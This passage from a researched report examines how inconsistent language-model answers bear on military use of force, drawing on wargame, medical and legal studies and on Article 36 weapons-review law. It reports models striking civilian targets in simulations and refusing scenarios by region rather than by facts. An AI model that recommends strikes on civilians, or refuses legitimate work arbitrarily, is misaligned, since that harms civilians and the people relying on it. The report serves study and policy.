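Civilian strikes clustered in certain simulations. Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.9 per simulation, or 27 in all, but they fell in only five simulations. GPT-4o's 45 fell in about ten, and LLaMA-3.1's 104 in 20. Each model therefore averaged roughly five civilian strikes in the simulations that had any. One likely reason is that the countries saw a summary of earlier actions, so one civilian strike could provoke more. Drinkall also found that the expected civilian casualties per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A small difference early in a campaign may therefore grow as the campaign continues.

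Civilian strikes cluster in some runs, so a test with only a few runs can mislead. Someone who ran Gemini-2.5 five times would have about a 40% chance of seeing no civilian strikes, and might report that the model respects the distinction between civilian and military targets.

Changing the region made no significant difference to civilian strikes, although ten simulations per model and region were enough to detect only a large one. Gemini-2.5 chose 1.8 times as many dual-use targets in the Middle East as in the South China Sea. Drinkall did not reword the prompts in any other way, and acknowledges that a list on which half the actions were strikes may have encouraged aggression. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often these models would recommend a strike on a hospital in real planning. The list less easily explains the differences between simulations that started in the same place.

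### Tactical decisions with missing and conflicting reports

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had nine models draft a course of action for each of 136 tactical scenarios, which were based on real conflicts since 1945 with the names removed. Its main tests changed the information or the model rather than the wording, so they measure robustness to bad conditions more than consistency on the same case.

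When Li and colleagues deleted 40% of the sentences in a scenario, the quality score of the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell from 0.84 to 0.74 out of 1. When they replaced 40% of the tactical data with conflicting reports, it fell to 0.48. A changed decision would not in itself be a fault, because a good officer would also decide differently with different information. But they found that models tended to pick one of the conflicting reports arbitrarily and ignore the rest. If the choice is arbitrary, a small change in wording could change which report a model picks, but they did not reword the reports to test this.

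Li and colleagues' results on small models are more relevant to the checkpoint. Engineers often compress a model to fit on a laptop by storing each weight with fewer digits. They compressed three small models from 16 bits per weight to 4 and measured how often each respected international humanitarian law when a scenario called for it. Llama-3.2-3B's score fell from 31.0% to 7.5%, and Phi-3 Mini's from 35% to 12%. An armed force that tested the full version but fielded the compressed one would in effect have tested a different model. All three models would also have been too slow for the checkpoint, where the truck reaches the barrier in 13 seconds, because they took 17 to 31 seconds per decision on average.

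Commercial models sometimes refused to answer, and their refusals depended more on which conflict a scenario came from than on its facts. The models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google refused every scenario drawn from the Arab-Israeli conflict. No model refused any scenario from the former Soviet Union, though Li and colleagues consider those just as violent. The laws of war don't vary by region, so these refusals are inconsistent in a way that a count of changed answers would miss. Operators would also have to decide in advance what a weapon should do when the model refuses to answer.

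The exact scores are somewhat uncertain. Three of the nine models tested also did the scoring, using checklists written by military lawyers. On a sample of 27 scenarios, individual models using the checklists matched the human experts' judgments 89% of the time on average. That is accurate enough to distinguish a score of 92% from one of 31%, but not to rank two models a few points apart.

### From crisis advice to the checkpoint

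None of these experiments asked a model whether to open fire on a particular vehicle or person. How far their results apply to such decisions depends on several differences, which don't all have the same implications.

Stylised scenarios probably overstate how often a model's answers would change in ordinary use. Jensen and colleagues used scenarios written to be ambiguous, to test judgment under uncertainty, whereas most vehicles at a checkpoint are plainly harmless. But a low overall rate could hide frequent disagreement on the hard cases. If one truck in fifty is a close call, and two runs disagree on half of those and never on the others, the flip rate is only 1%. A commander might find that reassuring, even though the model's answers on the close calls, where its judgment was needed, would be no more consistent than coin tosses.

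The strategic experiments have no correct answers, which limits what they can show about harm. One adviser may suggest a hotline to Beijing and another a complaint to the United Nations, and both may be sensible. Variation among reasonable options is much less serious than variation between a lawful strike and an unlawful one. Drinkall's simulations show more about harm, because a deliberate attack on a refugee camp is wrong whatever the strategy.

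All the models were general-purpose products, while a military system would add its own instructions and documents and perhaps further training. These additions could make the answers steadier by spelling out rules that the experiments left open, or they could introduce new sensitivities. Drinkall thinks the faults could plausibly persist after retraining, but did not test this. Jensen and colleagues argue that every configured system needs its own evaluation, which is the safer position when the Pentagon may replace the model within months.

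A president's staff seeking strategic advice also has time to ask the model the same question five times and see whether its answers differ, but soldiers with 13 seconds will see only one answer. However, a question with three permitted answers and written rules of engagement is narrower than "what should the president do?", and narrower questions produced steadier advice in the Taiwan game.

A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could take several hundred real checkpoint reports, including easy cases, and have soldiers rewrite them in their own words. They could then run each version through the model many times with the options in a fixed order, then again with the order changed, and count how often the model answered "engage" for a vehicle that had received "hold".

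## Experiments in medicine and law, where answers can be checked

Many medical and legal questions have a correct answer, unlike the strategic questions in the crisis experiments. If doctors agree beforehand that a patient needs an ambulance, researchers can tell whether a model's second answer was a mistake or another acceptable option.

### Reworded medical questions

Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, tested GPT-3.5, Llama3 and three models adapted to medical text (ClinicalBERT, BioLlama3 and BioBERT) on 100 multiple-choice medical questions. The study also reworded the questions, either by changing single words, such as with a synonym or a misspelling, or by restructuring sentences, for instance from active to passive. The models gave valid responses 98% to 99% of the time with the original wording, about 96% with changed words and 93% to 95% with restructured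 sentences. In one example, about a smoker with symptoms of a chronic lung disease, the model still diagnosed the disease after the word changes but ignored the required answer format. After the restructuring, it diagnosed fluid in the lungs.

These figures don't show how many diagnoses changed. Alkaeed defines the measure as the share of valid responses but also describes it as accuracy, and gives no count of changed answers. The other scores mostly measure text similarity and, as Alkaeed acknowledges, can miss a negation that reverses the meaning. At least one substitution was not a synonym, since "stethoscope" replaced "auscultation", which means listening to the body. Because of these problems, and because the models are several generations old, the study is only weak evidence of how much wording matters in medicine today.

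### The same patient, asked again

Newer studies have repeated identical questions about triage, the decision on how urgently a patient needs care. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave six models 50 patient descriptions, three times each. Half of the patients needed emergency care. Depending on the model, all three runs recommended the same level of care for 78% to 96% of the patients. Most of the confusion was between an outpatient appointment and staying at home. Four of the models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised every emergency on every run. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised the emergency in 93% of its responses about emergency patients. Its misses were spread over three of these 25 patients, so 12% of them would have received unsafe advice on at least one run.

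Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, asked three models the same 150 questions about breathing problems twice, about ten days apart. Physicians counted two answers as consistent if a patient would probably do the same thing after reading either. ChatGPT-5.5 was consistent on 94% of the questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash on 89% and Grok 4.1 on 85%. Contradictory advice was rare, at 0.7% to 3.3%.

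Grok gave 111 acceptable answers in the first round and 108 in the second, but its agreement score implies that its answers to roughly two dozen questions switched between acceptable and unacceptable. The physicians used the public websites, so the companies may also have changed something between the rounds. Consistent advice could be dangerous too. In the first round, ChatGPT recommended too little urgency for 8% of the high-risk questions, and Grok for 22%.

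### Split decisions in American appeals courts

The best-known legal study, *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025), deliberately used 500 hard cases, in which US federal appeals judges had split over who should win. OpenAI's o1 model summarised the facts and both sides' best arguments, and changed the names so that other models would be less likely to recognise the case. Three models then each chose the winner of every case 20 times, at a temperature of zero. A case counted as unstable for a model if even one of the 20 answers differed.

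| Model | Unstable cases | Answers that matched the court's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The model o1, whose temperature is fixed at 1, was also tested on 50 of the cases and was unstable on 14 of them. All these rates would probably have been lower with fewer than 20 runs per case.

A legal expert compared pairs of answers that reached opposite conclusions and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in the weight given to each argument. Because both positions are defensible, this variation reduces accuracy little, but courts still don't accept it. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme cite a Virginia judge who was removed from office by the state's supreme court after settling a child custody dispute by tossing a coin.

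The models mostly wavered on different cases. Only 24 cases were unstable for all three models, though that is about twice as many as chance would produce. Close calls may therefore be hard to set aside in advance, because a case that is close for one model may not be close for another, or for a person sorting the cases. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) notes that the task requires a full accounting of the issues in each case, which is broader than a focused question about what a legal term means. Narrower questions made models steadier in the Taiwan wargame, and might do so in law too.

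The closest follow-up with newer models, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), varied the arguments but did not measure whether judges gave the same answer on repeated runs. It used 15 split court decisions from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 model set-ups, including versions of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acted as judges. The better advocate typically won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge, even though sides were assigned at random.

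Some of this effect is legitimate, because a judge should respond to a good argument. But Suttle and Lillis reasoned that if better content explained the advantage, the advantage should shrink when every advocate received the arguments from the real case. It barely shrank for the leading commercial models, which suggests that presentation mattered as well.

### Whether disagreement reveals errors

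If runs disagree mainly when a model is likely to be wrong, operators could use disagreement to decide which cases to refer to a person. Two studies from autumn 2026 make it possible to test this.

Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, ran GPT-5.2 ten times on each of 50 notes from simulated telephone calls, asking it to choose one of five levels of urgency. It was right every time on 28 notes and wrong every time on 12. Its answer changed between runs on the other ten.

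In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems whether a contract supported, contradicted or did not mention a given statement. In the larger of their repeated tests, four systems answered one such question about each of 93 contracts 12 times. The prompts used four layouts, which differed in how many other statements were visible and which answers the system had to give. One of the systems, Jev, is a fast, cheap product that chooses from fixed options. The table is calculated from the results of both studies.

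| System and task | Cases with the same answer every time | Accuracy on those cases | Accuracy on the other cases | Share of all errors made with complete agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, triage | 40 of 50 | 70% | 49% | 70% |
| Jev, contracts | 84 of 93 | 80% | 33% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, contracts | 77 of 93 | 86% | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, contracts | 72 of 93 | 89% | 50% | 43% |
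| Claude Sonnet 5, contracts | 76 of 93 | 92% | 51% | 42% |

Every system was much less accurate on the cases where its answers changed, so inconsistency was a warning sign. But consistent answers could also be wrong, and a nurse who reviewed only the notes on which GPT-5.2's answers changed would have missed 70% of its wrong answers. Even with Claude Sonnet 5, the nurse would have missed 42%.

Running a model again can't expose a mistake that it makes every time. When GPT-5.2 erred, it usually recommended too much urgency, which looks more like a consistent tendency than uncertainty. Jev gave the same wrong answer all 12 times on 17 contracts. Thirteen of those contracts did not mention the point, and Jev treated that silence as support or contradiction. A model at the checkpoint would make the same kind of error if it treated a report's silence about the driver's intentions as evidence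 of hostility.

Jev was also the most self-consistent of the four systems, but it had the lowest overall accuracy, and its unanimous answers were less accurate than those of the other three.

### What an average can hide

GPT-5.2 averaged 66% accuracy on the triage notes, but its accuracy on individual notes was rarely near that figure. It was always right on most of them, always wrong on about a quarter, and right 49% of the time on the ten where its answer changed. This supports the claim that an average can hide a group of cases on which a model is right only about half the time.

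However, even on those ten notes, the model gave its most common answer in 73% of runs on average. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 also came just short of complete agreement across runs on many of the unstable appeals cases. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a wider spread when two AI models repeatedly chose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions. Flip rates averaged about 14%. One model never changed its choice on eight of the questions and the other never did on ten, but flip rates approached 50% on a few questions. Hidden groups of unstable cases therefore seem common, but probably only a minority of those cases are close to evenly split between answers.

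Repeating an identical prompt also missed some of the unstable cases. On a separate set of 30 contract questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer to each question in all 12 runs of an identical prompt. When Zhang and colleagues divided the 12 runs among the four layouts, it changed its answer on three questions. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer on one question with the identical prompt and on seven with the varied layouts. Gemini's accuracy was 83.3% in both tests, so the difference in its consistency could not be seen from accuracy alone.

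An invented example shows why equal accuracy can have different consequences. Two models must decide whether each of 100 patients needs an ambulance. Model A is always right on 90 patients and always wrong on the other 10. Model B is always right on 80 and has a 50% chance of being right on each of the other 20, so it gets 80 + 10 = 90 right on average. The table shows the expected results if each model judges every patient twice.

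| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Patients on whom the two runs differ | 0 | 10 |
| Flip rate | 0% | 10% |
| Patients on whom both runs are wrong | 10 | 5 |

If a doctor reviews every patient on whom the runs differ and always decides correctly, five of model B's errors remain, compared with all ten of model A's. But if there is time for only one run, each model makes ten errors on average, and model A's are easier to guard against because they are the same on every run.

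A model can also have a higher flip rate without a hidden group. A third model that was right 90% of the time on every patient would have a flip rate of 18%, but both runs would be wrong for only one patient in 100.

Zhang and colleagues found a real pair of models much like A and B. On the 30 contract questions, Jev was 79.4% accurate and Qwen-3.5-9B, a small open model, was 79.2% accurate. Jev answered 23 questions correctly all 12 times and gave the same wrong answer all 12 times on five. Qwen answered only 18 correctly every time and was consistently wrong on two. On the other ten, Qwen changed its answer or failed to give a valid one.

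Pass-or-fail scores can hide even larger changes when a model takes actions. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) had small open models order tests and medicines in a simulated hospital record system, running each of 50 tasks five times. At a temperature of 0.7, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model placed orders in 43 tasks, and the orders differed between runs in all 43. In 28 of them, the differences included a recorded value, a dose or the substance to be tested. Yet the benchmark marked 22 of the 43 tasks as failed in all five runs, so their scores didn't change. Bellibatlu and colleagues don't expect these rates to apply to other models, and a larger model would probably do better.

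### From patients and contracts to the use of force

Disagreement between runs is probably a limited warning sign of error in decisions about force too, because a model that has learned a wrong rule will tend to apply it on every run, whatever the subject. The percentages from these experiments transfer much less well, because the conditions differ.

The checkpoint case differs partly because the soldiers have only 13 seconds. A triage nurse can ask the caller another question, and the losing side in a trial can often appeal, but the soldiers can do neither. Caution is also more dangerous at the checkpoint. Sending a borderline patient to hospital wastes money and a bed but seldom kills anyone, whereas holding fire on a suspicious truck may let a bomb reach the barrier.

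Another difference is that an adversary may try to deceive the model. Patients may play down their symptoms, but they rarely try to defeat the triage system, whereas the driver of a car bomb has a strong reason to pose as a farmer. The courtroom experiment comes closer, because each advocate wrote part of the prompt in order to win. But the judge also saw the other side's argument, while a false message planted by an enemy may arrive with nothing to contradict it.

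Battlefield reports are also likely to be less detailed than the notes in these studies, which experts had edited to contain enough detail for a decision. Janiszewski and colleagues built a second system in which GPT-5.2 answered yes-or-no questions from nurses' guidelines and a fixed rule turned the answers into a decision. It was right all ten times on 47 of the 50 notes, which the guidelines' publisher had written to test them. The system also assumed that anything a note did not mention was absent. Its accuracy was 41% and 58% on two outside sets of cases, which clinical experts considered too sparse to judge without further questions. Written rules of engagement could make a checkpoint model more consistent in the same way, but if the model assumed that no child was present because a report did not mention one, it could consistently make the same fatal mistake.

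Medical errors can cause irreversible harm, as errors in war can, because a missed emergency can kill. But doctors often learn later what was wrong with a patient and can then check the model's advice against the diagnosis. After a strike destroys a truck, nobody may ever establish who was inside, so the operators may never learn which of the model's answers were wrong.

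## What a legal weapons review requires

A state may never learn which of its strikes were mistakes, so the checks it makes before using a weapon are important, and the main legal one is the weapons review. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The treaty does not specify how much of a weapon's behaviour its users must be able to foresee, and whether an inconsistent language model can pass the review depends on that.

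### Who has to conduct reviews

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol and so have this duty, but most seem to neglect it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 article that put the number of states known to conduct reviews at fewer than 20. The true number could be higher because states usually keep their reviews secret, which also prevents outsiders from judging whether a review was thorough or a formality.

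The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the treaty that contains Article 36. It reviews weapons as a matter of policy and has stated that it doesn't regard Article 36 as customary law, which binds states outside the treaty too. Israel, another non-party, also conducts reviews. A policy can be as strict as a treaty, but a government can drop it without breaking international law.

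The ICRC argues that a duty to review also follows from the 1949 Geneva Conventions, whose parties must "respect and ensure respect" for international humanitarian law. This duty would cover the United States. Buchan accepts a narrower version that requires a state to check a weapon before fielding it, and only against international humanitarian law. The duty in Article 36 begins earlier, when a state first studies a weapon, and covers every rule of international law that binds the state.

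States can choose the form of the review and may assign it to a standing committee, a single official, or even a commander in the field with a legal adviser. Buchan doubts that many commanders could review a complex AI system, because they would lack the technical knowledge and could not easily consult experts. A state that buys a weapon must also conduct its own review. According to the ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews, which Buchan quotes, the buyer can't simply rely on the seller's or another state's view of the weapon's legality. Armed forces buy language models from companies that run many safety tests, and under this rule those tests can inform a review but can't replace it.

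### When advice counts as a means of warfare

If a model controls the gun at the checkpoint, reviewers have to examine the model as part of the weapon. A component counts as part of a weapon system when it is an "integral element" of that system, such as a missile's targeting sensor. Buchan treats all of Israel's Iron Dome air defence as one weapon system because an unbroken chain runs from identifying an incoming rocket to engaging it.

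A model is not part of the weapon if an officer stands between it and the gun, but it may still be a "means" of warfare. Lawyers typically define this as equipment that is not itself a weapon but has a direct impact on a force's offensive capability. Buchan applies this definition to three systems that Israel used in its war with Hamas. Lavender marks suspected militants as potential targets, Gospel does the same for buildings, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. Buchan considers all three to be means of warfare because they inform the choice of targets, even though people make the final decisions. Software that only maps terrain or helps a pilot navigate is not a means of warfare.

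By that test, the language model in the Maven Smart System would probably count if it helped to produce and rank lists of targets. But the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems. A US Army definition from 1979 limits a weapon system to the components that directly injure people or damage property, and a chatbot that summarises intelligence does not easily fit that definition. The best-documented use of a language model in war may therefore fall outside the American legal review, although the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons adds policy requirements for some systems.

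### Whether the law demands predictability

Article 36 doesn't use the word "predictability". Reviewers have to apply the rest of international law, so any requirement of predictability must come from the rules on weapons and attacks. The argument that those rules require it is as follows.

1. A review takes place before the weapon is in use, so the reviewer has to judge what will happen when soldiers use it.
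2. International humanitarian law prohibits weapons that users can't direct at a specific military objective. A soldier directs a rifle by aiming it. A commander directs an autonomous weapon only by choosing where, when and with what instructions to activate it, because the weapon then selects the targets. Those choices amount to directing it only if the commander can foresee what kinds of things it will attack.
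3. The law also prohibits weapons whose effects users can't limit as the law requires. If users can't foresee the effects, they can limit them only by crude means, such as confining the weapon to an empty area.
4. The duty of distinction obliges commanders to attack only fighters and military objectives. The duty falls on people and states, and a machine can't take it over, so a commander needs good reason to expect that the weapon will attack nothing else.
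5. The duty of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. A commander who has no basis for expecting one result over another can't make that comparison.
6. The duty of precaution obliges commanders to do everything feasible to verify targets and minimise civilian harm. To choose precautions that will work, they need to know when the weapon tends to go wrong.
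7. A reviewer therefore can't conclude that soldiers could use the weapon lawfully unless they will be able to foresee its effects well enough to follow these rules.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) makes the same connection. It comments on draft international rules for autonomous weapons and treats the draft's requirements of predictability and reliability as a way to implement the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

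This argument supports requiring enough foresight to obey the law, which is less than foreseeing every output. Gunners can't tell exactly where each shell will land, but they know how widely their shells scatter, so they can check the area where one might land before they fire. The law permits that kind of uncertainty. A language model, however, may err by selecting a farmer's truck as the target, and nobody can mark out in advance an area that contains all such errors.

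A narrower reading of the duty starts from the rule that reviewers judge a weapon's normal or expected use and ignore possible misuse. Rifles are lawful, for example, even though any rifle can kill a civilian. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can approve it and give commanders a checklist so that they deploy it only in suitable conditions. On this reading, the reviewer doesn't have to foresee how the vehicle would behave in conditions where commanders may not use it, such as a storm.

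On the narrower reading, users need foresight in fewer circumstances, but they still need it in those. Good test results justify approval only if the weapon will behave in the approved conditions as it did in the tests. Soldiers must also be able to recognise those conditions. A commander can see that it is raining, but nobody at the checkpoint can see that a sergeant has just worded a report in a way that the model handles badly, so a reviewer can't write that condition into a checklist. Prompt sensitivity is therefore a problem for a language model on either reading of the law.

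### Test success without an explanation

A weapon might distinguish civilians from combatants very well in tests even if nobody can explain how. Buchan warns that "such compliance may be more luck than judgement". The system may also face conditions that were missing from its training data, or keep learning after the review. An enemy may deceive it, for instance by altering a school bus so that the system mistakes it for a military transport.

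Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because large trials have shown that they work. Similarly, a very large test on realistic cases would be good evidence about similar cases, even without an explanation of why the system works. An explanation matters more when conditions differ from the test. The rule-based triage system that Janiszewski and colleagues built did far worse on less detailed cases from elsewhere than on the notes written to test it, and a reviewer who had seen only those notes would have had no warning of the drop.

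In Buchan's account, technical experts have to satisfy the reviewers that an AI system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewers may have to impose strict conditions, such as allowing the system only for defence, only in stable and predictable surroundings, or only under constant, direct human control. If no workable condition is enough, they can conclude that the weapon may not be used. The ICRC's 2006 guide likewise advises reviewers to attach conditions to an approval, which the armed force can then write into its rules of engagement.

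Buchan's approach puts the burden of proof on those who want to field the weapon. This matters a great deal for language models because researchers have not established how often a current model would change its answer at a checkpoint. That gap in the evidence counts against the weapon's developers, whereas it would help them if opponents had to prove that the rate was too high.

Boulanin (2025) concluded in *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* that generative AI models were not correct, reliable or predictable enough for critical software in weapons. Boulanin's institute, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), had earlier set out three conditions for using autonomous weapons lawfully. Users must be able to foresee reliably whether a weapon's effects would break the law, they must be able to operate it within the rules on attacks, and investigators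 must be able to trace what it did back to the people responsible. Boulanin argues that generative AI makes all three harder to meet because even its developers often can't explain its behaviour, no formal method exists for measuring its reliability, and tests can't cover every situation it might encounter.

Models have become far more capable since Boulanin wrote in April 2025, so the verdict on correctness is out of date. The concern about reliability is less dated, since the AI agents Rabanser and colleagues tested had improved much less in reliability than in accuracy.

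Boulanin also sees possible legal benefits. A model that interprets a whole scene might recognise that a soldier is wounded or surrendering, which software that only detects separate objects would miss. Boulanin grants that a pause until researchers can measure reliability would be reasonable, but the major powers are unlikely to accept one. The practical recommendations are therefore to restrict each system to a well-defined use and test it thoroughly for that use.

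### The ICRC's proposed ban

The ICRC wants states to go beyond case-by-case reviews. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) explains that a weapon is unpredictable if its operator can't predict the outcome of using force, because of either its design or the way it is used. Under the treaty, other autonomous weapons would remain lawful, with limits on the types of target and on where, how long and how widely armed forces could use them.

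The ICRC adds that AI, and "non-deterministic" AI in particular, "exponentially increases unpredictability", but it gives no measurement to support "exponentially". The emphasis on determinism could also mislead, because a deterministic model can still reverse its answer when the wording of the prompt changes. The definition that JURIST reports is more useful because it depends on what the operator can foresee, not on how the software works.

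Another ICRC proposal would make the checkpoint weapon unlawful, however consistent its model was. It would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A pickup truck is a civilian object that becomes a military objective only when someone uses it for a military purpose, for instance by loading it with explosives. The ICRC proposes this limit because an object's use can change. A bus that carried troops in the morning may be full of civilians when the weapon strikes it.

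### A model that is wrong in 1% of runs

Suppose an armed force proposes to let a model control the gun at the checkpoint, and tests show that the model wrongly answers "engage" in 1% of runs on harmless vehicles. If 200 harmless vehicles arrive each day, the model will fire on an average of two a day, with an 87% chance of firing on at least one on any given day.

Article 36 sets no maximum error rate, so the reviewer has to apply the rules on attacks. Who uses the road partly determines whether soldiers can direct this weapon at military objectives. The table shows what happens when 10,000 vehicles approach, assuming that the model also fires on every car bomb.

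| Share of vehicles that carry bombs | Bombs attacked | Harmless vehicles attacked | Share of attacks that hit harmless vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 9 in 10 | 9,000 | 10 | 0.1% |

On an ordinary road, where perhaps one vehicle in 10,000 carries a bomb, nearly all the attacks would hit civilians. It would be hard to argue that anyone was directing such a weapon at military objectives. If the army had closed the road and cleared it of civilians, and most vehicles that still came were hostile, about one attack in 900 would be a mistake. A reviewer could therefore reject the model for use on ordinary roads but approve the same model on condition that the road is closed.

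Proportionality doesn't excuse the errors, because it governs harm to bystanders during an attack on a military objective, and here the civilians are themselves the target. The law allows for some mistakes, so a soldier who reasonably mistakes a truck for a bomb has not necessarily broken it. But a commander who activates a weapon with a known error rate has foreseen that mistakes will happen, even if nobody can foresee which trucks they will involve.

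Under the duty of precaution, the commander should probably have an officer check each "engage" if that is feasible within the 13 seconds. Additional Protocol I also requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. If a model answers "engage" to one wording of a report and "hold" to another, the difference may be only a quirk of the model, but it may also mean that the facts leave room for doubt. At a temperature of zero, the soldiers would see a single firm answer, with no sign that the rule on doubt might apply.

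A reviewer would also need to know how the errors are distributed. Suppose every one of them involves a truck that tows a trailer. The reviewer can then require that a human decide on all vehicles with trailers. If the errors instead fall at random on any harmless truck, no condition about the trucks will help, and the reviewer can only reduce the number of vehicles the weapon faces or require human approval. The position is worse if the errors come from certain wordings that nobody has identified. The 1% then applies only to the mix of wordings in the tests, and the rate could be 5% in a unit whose soldiers happen to write in a different style. (Working out how many tests would settle the matter is a statistical problem of its own.)

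Inconsistency therefore matters in a review mainly because it makes useful conditions hard to write. Buchan suggests three conditions. Limiting the weapon to defence would change little at a checkpoint, where its use is already defensive. Restricting it to stable surroundings would help only if the wording of the reports were stable too, which might be possible if soldiers filled in a fixed form. Direct human control would work best, provided the officer really checks each answer, but the model would then no longer make the lethal decision. A reviewer who required such control would reach the same conclusion as the argument from inconsistency, for this weapon at this checkpoint.

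### When a changed model is a new weapon

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, and software changes often. Buchan argues that an existing weapon becomes new when it undergoes a material change, which reviewers must assess case by case. For example, software that defends a state's own networks needs a new review if engineers modify it to pursue attackers into the attackers' networks, but a drone doesn't need one if engineers only make it smaller and lighter to save fuel. Buchan therefore rejects the idea that states must review AI weapons continuously. Australia's official guide extends the review of autonomous weapons over their whole life, from inception through acquisition to service. British policy calls for further review after any change in a system's use or capability.

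The material-change test works well when people can tell from the nature of a change whether it will matter, but with language models they often can't. In tests by Li and colleagues, a small Llama model complied with international humanitarian law far less often after compression, which shrinks a model so that it fits on a laptop and seems as minor as making a drone lighter. An equally minor-seeming instruction to be less wordy made Anthropic's programming tool produce worse code.

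Someone therefore has to test the model after every change to find out whether that change was material, and testing is a large part of the review. For language models, this brings Buchan's position closer to Australia's. The remaining dispute is whether lawyers must reconsider the approval when the results have hardly changed. Boulanin recommends a repeatable validation process for every significant update, which is sensible, but engineers can't always tell in advance which updates are significant. It would be safer to repeat the same tests after every update and have the lawyers reconsider the approval if the answers have changed. The tests would have to compare individual decisions as well as averages.

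The standing instructions shape every decision, so they are as much a part of the weapon as the weights are, and someone should test any new version of them. A new report from a soldier also changes the prompt, but it is part of using the weapon, not a change to it. No lawyer could review every report, so the original review has to cover the full range of ways soldiers are likely to write.

When an armed force switches from one company's model to another's, all the weights change, which is almost certainly a material change. The Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting new frontier models would leave little time for a serious review if such a model controlled a weapon. Silent updates are even harder to handle, because a state can't review a change it doesn't know about. A reviewer could approve only a frozen copy that the armed force runs on its own machines.

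### The Geneva talks

A state must also repeat its reviews when its legal obligations change, according to Buchan, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would change them. States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus. From 2024, its group of governmental experts worked on a shared draft.

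The December version of the GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (2025) would have prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". It also called for legal reviews, and for further review of any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. A change to the prompt or model could easily have such an effect. The draft did not contain the words "predictability" or "reliability".

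Both ideas appeared in the draft of July 2026. Paragraph 39 would have required states to ensure that the functions that identify, select and engage targets are, in the ICRC's words, "adequately predictable and reliable". It also covered traceability and explainability. The word "adequately" leaves open the hardest question, which is how predictable and reliable these functions must be. One reviewer might accept an error rate that another would refuse, and a state could claim to comply without publishing any figure.

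EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records that the experts adopted their final report on 4 September. They had revised the text first. During the session, one delegation attached particular importance to the provisions on reliability, predictability and traceability, according to a United Nations transcript. A week later, at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental changes that a few delegations had demanded at the last minute. The chair's summary of the adopted text mentioned a requirement that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances, but did not name predictability or reliability. The July wording is therefore a guide to what many states wanted, but it may differ from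 what they adopted.

The report doesn't bind anyone. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the agreed elements create no new legal obligations, according to another United Nations transcript. Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies to weapons with AI and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report fell short of the progress states had made, but that it gave them enough to begin negotiating a treaty.

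The review conference in Geneva in November gave the experts two more years to work on an instrument on autonomous weapons, without committing anyone to a treaty. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States was among the states that opposed a mandate to negotiate binding rules, according to a Swissinfo report reproduced in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Switzerland's foreign ministry welcomed the outcome as a significant step, while campaigners called it the lowest common denominator.

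Even such a treaty would leave out much of the current military use of language models. The December draft covered only weapons that identify, select and engage targets "without intervention by a human operator". Its rules would not apply if an officer approved each strike on a model's recommendation, even if the officer had little time to check the recommendation. Article 36 would still apply to parties that treat such software as a means of warfare, but the United States is not a party and does not review means of warfare.

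## What commanders and defence ministries require before they delegate

A weapons review establishes whether soldiers could lawfully use a weapon at all. A commander then has to decide whether to use it at a particular place and time, and defence ministries have their own rules about what must be known before that decision.

### What a commander has to foresee

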